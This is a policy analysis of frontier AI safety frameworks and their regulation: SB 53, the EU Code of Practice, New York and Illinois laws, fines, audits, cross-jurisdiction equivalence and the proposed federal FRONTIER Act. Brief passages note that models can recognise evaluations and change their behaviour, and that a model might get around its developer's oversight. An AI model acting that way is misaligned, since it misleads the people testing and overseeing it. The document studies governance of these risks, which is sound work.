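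Legal penalties could also affect test results. Under Anthropic's previous Responsible Scaling Policy, the company might have had to pause development if it declared that a model had reached one of the higher capability thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked those capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but a legal penalty would presumably add to that pressure. Outsiders can see vague wording, but they may never learn that a company interpreted a borderline result in its own favour.

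Karnofsky also thinks fixed promises can misdirect effort. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that make a model's weights harder to steal, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He worries that this drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

Yet he believes the same policy made Anthropic better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in the areas of greatest concern. The work involved many departments with different priorities, and a public goal with leadership support helped them cooperate, even though no law enforced the goal. Some of a framework's value comes from its use inside the company, and that value could suffer if lawyers start to write the framework.

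### Letting the law set a minimum

One reply is that the law should set some of a framework's content. If every framework has to contain a measurable limit on help with biological weapons, no company gains an advantage by leaving it out. But SB 53 doesn't specify any standards or methods (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the Code lets each company choose where to set its tiers.

Ayobami would have regulators define the levels by listing things a model can do, so a company would gain nothing from vague drafting. In his illustration, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at an AI company belongs in the third of four levels for autonomy. A developer could release it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to medium. If a developer expected its model to reach the fourth level, which includes fully automated AI research, it would have to stop development until it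 had suitable safeguards.

Someone would have to keep such a list current, though. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 may benefit from not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. She accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't think the companies should either.

Review by a regulator would help clarify the wording of company frameworks. If a framework said "we may consider a pause", an official could ask what would make the company pause and settle the ambiguity before the company had a model to sell. The AI Office can already do this with signatories of the Code, and New York's new office could ask for frameworks, but California has no equivalent.

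Limiting changes that weaken a framework would also help. Under the state laws, a developer can lower its standards shortly before a model would fail them. A legislature could impose a 90-day wait on any weaker version, or hold each model to the framework in force when its training began. Improvements could take effect immediately, but it is difficult to decide which changes are improvements. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed the pause pledge but added public risk reports, and reasonable people disagree about whether the policy got better overall.

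### What banks' stress tests suggest

Banking offers a precedent for a regulator taking over part of a company's own plan. Before the 2008 crisis, US banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a bad economy, so a bank could choose a fairly gentle recession. Ayobami explains that under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios ranging from a baseline to "severely adverse". Banks had to use them but could still estimate their losses with their own models.

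An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. It might specify a scenario, such as a science graduate with a small budget trying to make a known pathogen with the model's help, and let each developer decide how to test it. Developers couldn't choose an easy scenario, and their results would at least concern the same danger.

The analogy with bank stress tests fails because AI risk is harder to measure. A stress test estimates losses in money, which a regulator can compare with the bank's capital. AI developers have no common unit of risk and no long record of past losses from which to estimate future ones. Recent AI models can also recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, which a loan portfolio can't do. Standard scenarios would make companies easier to compare, but they wouldn't correct a misleading test.

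### Have frameworks become weaker or stronger?

No study appears to have properly compared frameworks before and after SB 53 and the Code took effect. The closest evidence is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the SaferAI study of twelve frameworks. It tracked two companies that changed their frameworks during the research.

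| Company and revision | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to outside testing of safeguards | "May" give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Will notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Automated research threshold gives doubled progress as an example | "Substantially accelerating", with no figure |
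| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Will update the safety case | "May" update it if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | No mention of competitors' risk in release decisions | Can justify release by a small increase in risk over competitors' models |

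The later versions appeared in August and September 2025, just after the Code was published and before SB 53 took effect. They fit the prediction that companies write less as enforcement approaches. But competition was also intensifying, and either company might have kept stricter rules in internal documents. xAI's earlier text was a draft full of placeholders, so its August version was more complete even though some promises were weaker.

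However, a framework can cover every topic a law lists while committing the company to very little on each, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some evidence of this. As legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks, but the institute found that these still had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Stelling and colleagues found much the same in earlier frameworks, where every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

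SB 53 may also have required few changes at first. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things". If she is right, the law's effect will show mainly in whether companies keep their existing promises when those next become inconvenient, rather than in new promises.

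Researchers could test this by scoring each company's texts from mid-2025, December 2025 and December 2026 against the same criteria, without telling the scorers which version came first. They would need to score voluntary and compliance documents separately, to see whether promises had moved from one to the other. Developers that the laws don't cover could serve as a comparison group, because competition affects them too. The group would be small and not very similar to the leading companies, so the result would be suggestive at best. The test would also cover only what companies write, and whether they keep more of their promises matters more.

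### What a breach costs

For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

That is about 11 days' turnover. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 13 minutes' turnover, so the state would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach the same total.

The maximum matters less than what a company expects to pay. A company that thought only about money would compare the gain from a breach with this figure:

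expected penalty = chance of a penalty × number of violations × fine per violation

Suppose keeping a promise would delay a release and cost a company $50 million in profit. California fines a company at most $1 million for a single violation, so the company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught. In the EU, the maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of receiving that fine was above about 4%. But regulators don't always impose the maximum, and if the company expected a $100 million fine, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

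Stelling and colleagues call the meaning of a violation under SB 53 "legally unclear". If a Californian court counted each day without the promised safeguards as a separate violation, the company could owe $100 million after 100 days. With a 60% chance of losing the case, its expected penalty would be $60 million, enough to make the breach unprofitable. Modest fines that accumulate can therefore deter a company more than an enormous fine it doesn't expect to pay.

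The rule for counting violations also affects what companies write in their frameworks. If each broken promise is a separate violation, a company that makes forty precise promises risks up to $40 million in penalties, while a company that writes a vague framework risks almost nothing.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of a model's computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they could have reached 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $100 million and then $300 million for a model with $1 billion in computing costs.

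California is also weak at detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Relying on them can work when the evidence is public, as the quick challenge to GPT-5.3-Codex showed. It works much less well for promises about internal conduct, such as who could stop a training run, unless an employee speaks up.

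The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it has few people to do so. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

California can fine a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, whereas the European Commission has to show a breach of the AI Act, and departing from the framework is only evidence of a breach. The EU can impose a far larger fine, but California may have the easier case to prove.

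### Checking the process and judging the risk

A procedural audit checks whether a company did what it said it would, such as running the tests on time or having the right person approve the release. A substantive assessment examines whether the tests were any good and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A company that promised only an easy test could keep its promise and still fail a check on safety. If a company ran excellent tests three days late, it would break a procedural rule but perhaps create no safety problem.

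Most existing commitments are procedural. The Illinois audit will check compliance, as does the annual outside review in Anthropic's voluntary policy, according to GovAI. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest external audit score, 90%, to the Emirati company G42, which promised annual audits of compliance with its framework and outside advice on its assessments. OpenAI got 50% because it promised outside tests of its safeguards and security but no audit of whether it followed its framework. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

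Substantive assessment is harder because it needs a standard for acceptable risk. Frameworks typically have no explicit numerical risk limits like those in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Without such limits, assessors have to rely on judgement and could disagree about the same model, though they would have less to gain from its release than the developer does.

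Developers have become more open to compulsory assessment. In December 2025 Anthropic was asking for a federal transparency law with "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026 it was proposing a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft safety regulator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The institute found that OpenAI's plan gave much more detail on displacing state laws than on the methods, thresholds and assessors it depended on.

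The shortage of assessors has also been an argument for waiting. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it said broader outside review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic's later decision to bring in METR supports GovAI's point.

It is less clear whether the evaluators want a compulsory scheme, since METR and Apollo Research work with the developers under voluntary agreements. They would gain something from a compulsory one, because a company couldn't end their access after a critical report. Gallagher reports that another organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is starting to build the infrastructure that audits would need.

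SaferAI treats independent audit as a normal part of managing risk. Its study concludes that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate. The study leaves open whether frameworks should mainly serve companies' own learning or public accountability, but Touzet wants the Commission to use its enforcement powers "actively and early". Under those powers, the Commission can already compel a substantive assessment by appointing experts to evaluate a model for systemic risk.

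Yoshua Bengio's record suggests that he favours some compulsory external assessment. He supported SB 1047, which included an annual independent audit, and worked on the Code, although support for a bill doesn't prove support for every clause in it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he leads, notes the absence of standardised external audits and warns that frameworks alone may not ensure effective risk management, but it doesn't call for a legal duty.

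## By what legal means can different regimes be made compatible?

A developer can achieve some alignment alone by writing one document that meets several laws. The rest depends on the authorities, which can refer to the same standards, accept another authority's rule as equivalent to their own, or accept its tests and audits. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. According to the report, one purpose is to stop companies from shopping around for the most convenient regulator. A badly designed equivalence rule would make such shopping easier.

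### One document for several authorities

A framework written for the EU's Code of Practice would meet most of SB 53. Going by the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer would probably have to add:

- how it manages risk from using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight;
- how it deals with crimes such as extortion or theft that an unsupervised model could commit on a catastrophic scale;
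- how it draws on national standards, international standards and industry practice;
- how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.

To adapt its EU framework for California, a company would also have to publish it, with any redactions the law allows, along with a justification for each material change. New York would require more detail on some topics. Adapting a California framework for the EU is harder, because a framework written only for California could leave out harmful manipulation and the criteria for acceptable risk. A company that wants a single text should therefore start with the EU version.

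OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to address both California's law and the Code. Lawyers expect similar reuse between states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to list the documents they prepared for California or New York and check that they are up to date.

The drawback is that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its EU framework to give outside evaluators 20 business days with each model, which METR says is the minimum the Code recommends. If the developer files the same text in California and then gives evaluators 15 days, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, even though California doesn't require outside evaluation.

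It is unclear whether California can enforce some of the promises in companies' safety frameworks. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and its list of catastrophic risks doesn't include harmful manipulation. A company could argue that its promises about manipulation fall outside this definition and so can't be enforced under SB 53, even if it publishes them in the same document as its other promises.

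A company would avoid most of this by writing a common core with a short annex for each jurisdiction. It would state in each annex which law the annex is meant to satisfy and which models it covers. This format would save less work than a single text, but the company could update one annex without revising the others.

### Referring to standards in the law

Two jurisdictions whose laws refer to the same technical standard end up with the same requirements, even if the laws are otherwise very different. For example, since February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on how medical device manufacturers manage quality have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that many other regulators already used.

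The FDA's rule names the 2016 edition, so a newer edition has no effect in US law until the agency amends the rule. A law that instead referred to whichever edition is current would stay up to date, but a private committee could then change companies' legal duties without a vote by elected officials.

SB 53 avoids this choice because it doesn't name a standard. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards and industry practice, and could presumably comply by explaining that it had considered a standard and rejected it. But a developer that writes a standard into its framework has to follow it, so the law can make a standard binding only on companies that adopt it.

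California also has a way to bring its definitions closer to those of other jurisdictions. When the state's Department of Technology makes its annual recommendations on terms such as "frontier model", it must take account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must align with a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53, but it has no such duty to align with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations.

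### Accepting a federal rule in place of a state one

SB 53 does contain an equivalence clause, and it works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
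2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to comply by following the federal rule.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's section on incident reporting, to the extent that it meets the federal rule.
4. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation.

A developer that opts in and then falls short of the federal rule violates California law. This matters most for guidance documents, which are usually not binding. If a federal agency published guidance on incident reporting, California could enforce it against any developer that had chosen to rely on it, even if the agency itself had no power to do so.

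The clause doesn't apply to the rest of SB 53. A developer that followed a designated federal rule would still have to produce the framework and transparency reports that California requires.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has almost the same clause, limited to the duty to report incidents. SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly is broader, since compliance with a designated federal rule can count for the whole Act, but it sets stricter conditions. The federal rule must also match the Act on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, so that federal compliance satisfies only the corresponding Illinois requirements. That reading seems more sensible, since it's hard to see why a federal audit should excuse a company from protecting whistleblowers.

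The Illinois agency *shall* designate at least one federal rule, whereas California and New York *may* do so, and there may be no rule that qualifies. Under the Illinois audit condition, federal audits would have to cover both risk assessment and incident reporting. The state's own audit covers frameworks and transparency reports but not the section on reporting incidents, so on a strict reading, a federal audit identical to the Illinois one would not meet the condition.

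The next table applies the three clauses to hypothetical federal rules, each of which concerns catastrophic risk and uses the same incident triggers as the states.

| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 10 days | Could qualify | Too slow | Too slow |
| Report within 72 hours | Could qualify | Could qualify | Not enough without matching risk measures and audits |
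| Report within 72 hours, with risk measures and audits at least as strict as Illinois requires | Could qualify | Could qualify | Should qualify |

A federal rule can satisfy all three states only if it matches the strictest of them, so the clauses encourage a stricter common rule. This effect lasts only while the state laws remain in force, and federal preemption could end them.

No state is publicly known to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois clauses don't take effect until January 2027, and Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law that could qualify.

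### An Illinois bill that would have accepted EU rules

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for critical harms, offered three forms of equivalence. A developer with a safety protocol similar to the one the bill described could agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It could instead sign an agreement that let a federal agency test its models, including for cyber and biological risks, and publish information about released models. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" rules.

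The EU option had a serious flaw. The developer had to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but the bill didn't make its protection depend on following them. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it might still have been protected from lawsuits in Illinois. The Commission could have acted against the company in Europe, but that would have been little help to an injured person suing in Illinois.

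SB 53 deals with this problem by making a breach of the federal rule also a breach of state law. Any future clause that accepts the EU's rules would need a similar provision. It would also need to specify what happens when the Code changes, since Illinois would otherwise be giving legal effect to a text it had never reviewed.

The Illinois Senate sent *SB3444*, the most direct attempt to recognise EU rules in a US state, back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action listed for the bill. The bill combined recognition of EU rules with a liability shield. Legislators could object to either part without objecting to the other, so the bill's failure can't be attributed to recognition alone.

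### Accepting each other's evaluations and audits

Under mutual recognition, each authority keeps its own rules but accepts evidence that another authority, or an assessor it trusts, has already checked. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act provides for a version of this. It lets assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU carry out the checks that the Act requires for some high-risk AI systems. The Act has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

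Governments have shared evaluations of frontier models informally. In late 2024 the US and UK safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This saved the companies some testing time, but it didn't reduce their legal work because neither country had a law that the results could satisfy.

The best precedent is probably the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit of a manufacturer's quality system. The regulators started with a three-year pilot in 2014. They approve and supervise the private organisations that perform the audits. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, then against the extra requirements of each participating country where it sells.

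Each regulator decides how to use the audit result. Canada requires the certificate for all but its lowest-risk class of devices. The FDA accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. The programme doesn't determine whether a particular device is safe enough to sell.

Regulators could run a similar programme for frontier developers. An auditor would check shared requirements once, such as whether the company follows its framework, and then add a module for each jurisdiction. This suits the Illinois audit better than the Code's external evaluations, because developers change their models more often than their procedures. A result from March may not describe the model that customers use in June. An authority that accepted another body's evaluation would need to know the exact model version, which safeguards were active, what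 tools the model had and how hard the testers tried.

For now, Illinois and another state can't recognize each other's audits, because no other state requires one. Differences in strictness would also make some recognition one-way. California could safely accept an evaluation that met the Code's standards, because its own law requires no evaluation. The AI Office couldn't accept a California transparency report as a substitute, because the report contains only summaries.

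Weak testing capacity is a further obstacle. Most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. An authority that can't run a difficult test itself will struggle to judge the quality of a foreign test. The organisation wants countries to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which would have to come before formal recognition.

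### How the EU accepts foreign data protection laws

The EU has long experience of deciding whether another country's law is good enough. Under its data protection law, companies can send personal data abroad without extra safeguards if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision for the destination. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the protection there must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the law needn't be identical. The Commission looks at how the law works in practice, including whether an independent authority enforces it and when the state can access the data. It must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

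This worked well between the EU and Japan, which accepted each other's data protection rules in 2019, after Japan added protections for data from Europe. Japan didn't have to rewrite its general law, because the additions covered only the differences that mattered to the EU.

Reaching a lasting arrangement with the United States has been much harder. The Commission accepted a US scheme called Safe Harbour in 2000, and the Court struck it down in 2015, largely because American intelligence agencies had access to data. The Court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both times, thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers at short notice. A third arrangement dates from 2023 and survived a first court challenge in 2025.

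In both the medical-device programme and the decision on Japan, the laws were already comparable, each authority trusted the other to enforce them, and either could withdraw. California's and New York's laws are almost completely comparable. California's and the EU's are not, because the Commission, unlike California, can order a model off the market. Equivalence between California and the EU would probably have to begin with a narrow matter such as incident reports. California's legislature would first have to amend SB 53, because the law's equivalence clause covers only federal rules.

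The American cases also suggest that a right to withdraw needs a transition period. SB 53 requires the state to revoke a designation that no longer qualifies but gives developers no time to adjust. A company that had built its reporting around a federal rule could be subject to California's own deadline the day after a revocation.

### The state of technical standards

All of these means would work better with agreed technical standards, which are the least developed part. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, but not for the safety duties that apply to general-purpose models. The high-risk standards ran late, which was a main reason for the delay that the Digital Omnibus introduced. This suggests that a harmonised standard for models could take years too.

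The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. A company can have an outside body certify that it complies, and Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a certificate is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, which could help authorities decide whose audits to trust.

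In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It later drafted more specific guidance on the misuse of powerful models, issuing a second draft in January 2025. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers. In June 2025, the government gave the centre its present name and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This makes the centre a less obvious partner for the AI Office, although its technical work could still be useful to both bodies.

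The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards. These reports are closer to what frontier developers do than any ISO standard is. They could count as the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 mentions, in which case the companies would be writing the standard the law refers to. A government would need independent experts to check this work before adopting it.

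Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. A developer can probably find one to support most of its choices, so a claim to follow "international standards" means little unless the company names them.

### Would alignment settle on the weakest rule?

The main objection to alignment is that governments negotiating a common rule will agree only to what the least demanding of them accepts. New York offers some evidence for this, because it dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing high-risk models when it moved to a text close to California's SB 53. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited that ban as a reason to prefer the RAISE Act to SB 53.

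California's rule was also a low minimum to settle on. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, developers would have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could meet a duty like that even if it did little to manage those risks, as long as it said so.

Supporters reply that a shared minimum doesn't stop anyone from going further. Illinois, for example, copied most of California's text and then added the audit. A developer can still use one framework in both states and hire an auditor for Illinois. So the damage in New York came from lawmakers dropping a stricter duty, which they could have kept while adopting California's definitions and headings. Whether governments can keep stricter duties when they align their rules is a political question, and companies will always have a reason to describe an extra duty as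 a failure of alignment.

The second part of the objection is that alignment would lock in immature methods. Faveri and colleagues note that lawmakers who copy existing rules keep matters simple but entrench those rules, while lawmakers who write new ones may improve on them but add complexity. If several jurisdictions had agreed on a test for biological-weapons risk, they would all have to agree to replace it, and by then models might have learned to recognise it.

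This is a strong argument against harmonising tests and capability thresholds now, but a weak one against harmonising report forms, definitions of an incident or the point at which a deadline starts, because scientific progress is unlikely to show that a choice such as a 72-hour deadline was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes authorising federal agencies to start a formal standard-setting process. The standards could include minimum safety measures drawn from industry's own commitments. Agencies could then change the technical content without a new statute, although they could weaken it as easily as strengthen it.

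Supporters also argue that alignment frees safety staff from duplicate paperwork. Reliable figures for what these rules cost a frontier developer are hard to find, so it is worth working through an invented case. Suppose that one more jurisdiction keeps ten people busy full time, at $400,000 each:

10 × $400,000 = $4 million

A cost of $4 million hardly matters to a company with $5 billion in revenue, since it is only 0.08% of that revenue. But if the ten people came from a safety team of a hundred, a tenth of the team would be doing paperwork. For a company with $200 million in revenue, the same cost is 2%, which is a real burden, though the state laws exempt such a company from most of their duties.

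Whether compatible rules would save safety researchers time depends on the duty. Morrison Foerster suggests six steps for developers after the Illinois law, including reviewing whistleblower policies and preparing the disclosure statement. None requires a new test of a model, and lawyers and compliance staff could do most of the work. Compatible rules would save safety researchers much more time if several authorities each demanded their own evaluation of the same model, because few people can do that work well.

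Regulators' costs will be easier to measure, because New York and Illinois both charge large developers a share of what it costs to administer their laws. Once both states have sent out bills, the bills will show how much companies pay for two offices to read nearly the same documents.

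## Could federal law replace the US state rules?

Congress could preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing its own law. That law could bar states from adding stricter rules (a ceiling) or set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor). By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither for frontier AI, and the president can't impose either alone.

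### Why an executive order isn't enough

The US Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so a developer that must report to California must still do so after the president signs an order. Federal agencies can override state law by regulation in some fields, but only with power that Congress gave them. Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an order alone could not block state AI laws. He directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that opposes preemption, but his view is the conventional reading of the president's powers.

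The administration's allies first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. According to Butler, the moratorium would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI rules. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

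President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. A state can keep its law and give up the money unless the task force persuades a judge that the law is invalid.

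No court is publicly known to have struck down a state AI law as a result. The closest test was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act covered the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, but the state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit may therefore help change a state law even if no court decides whether the federal government was right.

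The administration can also lobby state legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier AI that resembled California's SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

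On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave alone general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and rules on a state's own use of AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework has no legal force, and *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework*, a law commentary on Mondaq, describes it as a policy roadmap for Congress.

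The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made another argument. On 1 July 2026 it voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts recognise implied preemption, for example when a company can't obey both state and federal law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its argument applies poorly to the frontier laws. They mostly require documents, reports and audits, and there is no federal frontier safety statute for those duties to conflict with.

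### The drafts in Congress

The first serious federal bill on frontier models appeared as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state law. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed and wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

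Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, borrowed heavily from the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This wording could have covered laws on much more than catastrophic risk. Tech Times reports that an FAQ from Trahan's office listed a California law on training-data summaries among those the draft would displace.

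On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would preempt state law permanently, but in fewer areas than the draft. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, which count affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
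|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a published framework, an annual audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

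The state laws use only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion would avoid most state duties but count as "large" under the bill. A laboratory that spent as much but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. This is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

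A large developer would have to publish a framework and follow it, much as in California. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how little companies could promise. The annual audit, which closely follows the one in Illinois, would check whether the developer complied with its own framework.

### Who would judge whether a model is safe enough

Unlike the Illinois auditor, the bill's independent verification organisations would assess whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Under Secretary would license these organisations, and each very large developer would have to hire one. The organisation would report its findings at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time.

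The bill defines "acceptable" by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

If the assessor expected $50 billion in benefits, the model could pass. Many people would reject a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that size whatever the benefits, especially since the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. For a new model, both numbers would also be guesses.

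An assessor could recommend corrective action, and the developer would have 14 days to reply with what it had done or planned to do. The assessor would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The penalty clause covers failures such as not hiring an assessor, refusing access or not submitting the reply, but it doesn't clearly apply to a developer that submits a poor plan and releases the model anyway. The developer would have to publish a summary of the unfavourable assessment, and customers might react, but the assessment wouldn't by itself stop a release.

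The power to stop one would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The process would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
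2. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one.
4. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

Federal courts could review a final order, but could hear only constitutional claims while the order was provisional. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully ignored one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

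No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had criticised the use of legal powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. The new clause would address part of that problem, but an export control order based on another national security concern might still be lawful.

For most other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. California's law does not specify whether each day counts separately. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

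### What section 9 would leave to the states

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for children.

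The word "new" could cover any duty beyond the federal ones, which seems to be the summary's interpretation, or only duties that a state creates after the federal law passes. A state could argue for the second meaning to try to keep its existing law. The ban on "enforcing" such duties weakens that argument but doesn't rule it out.

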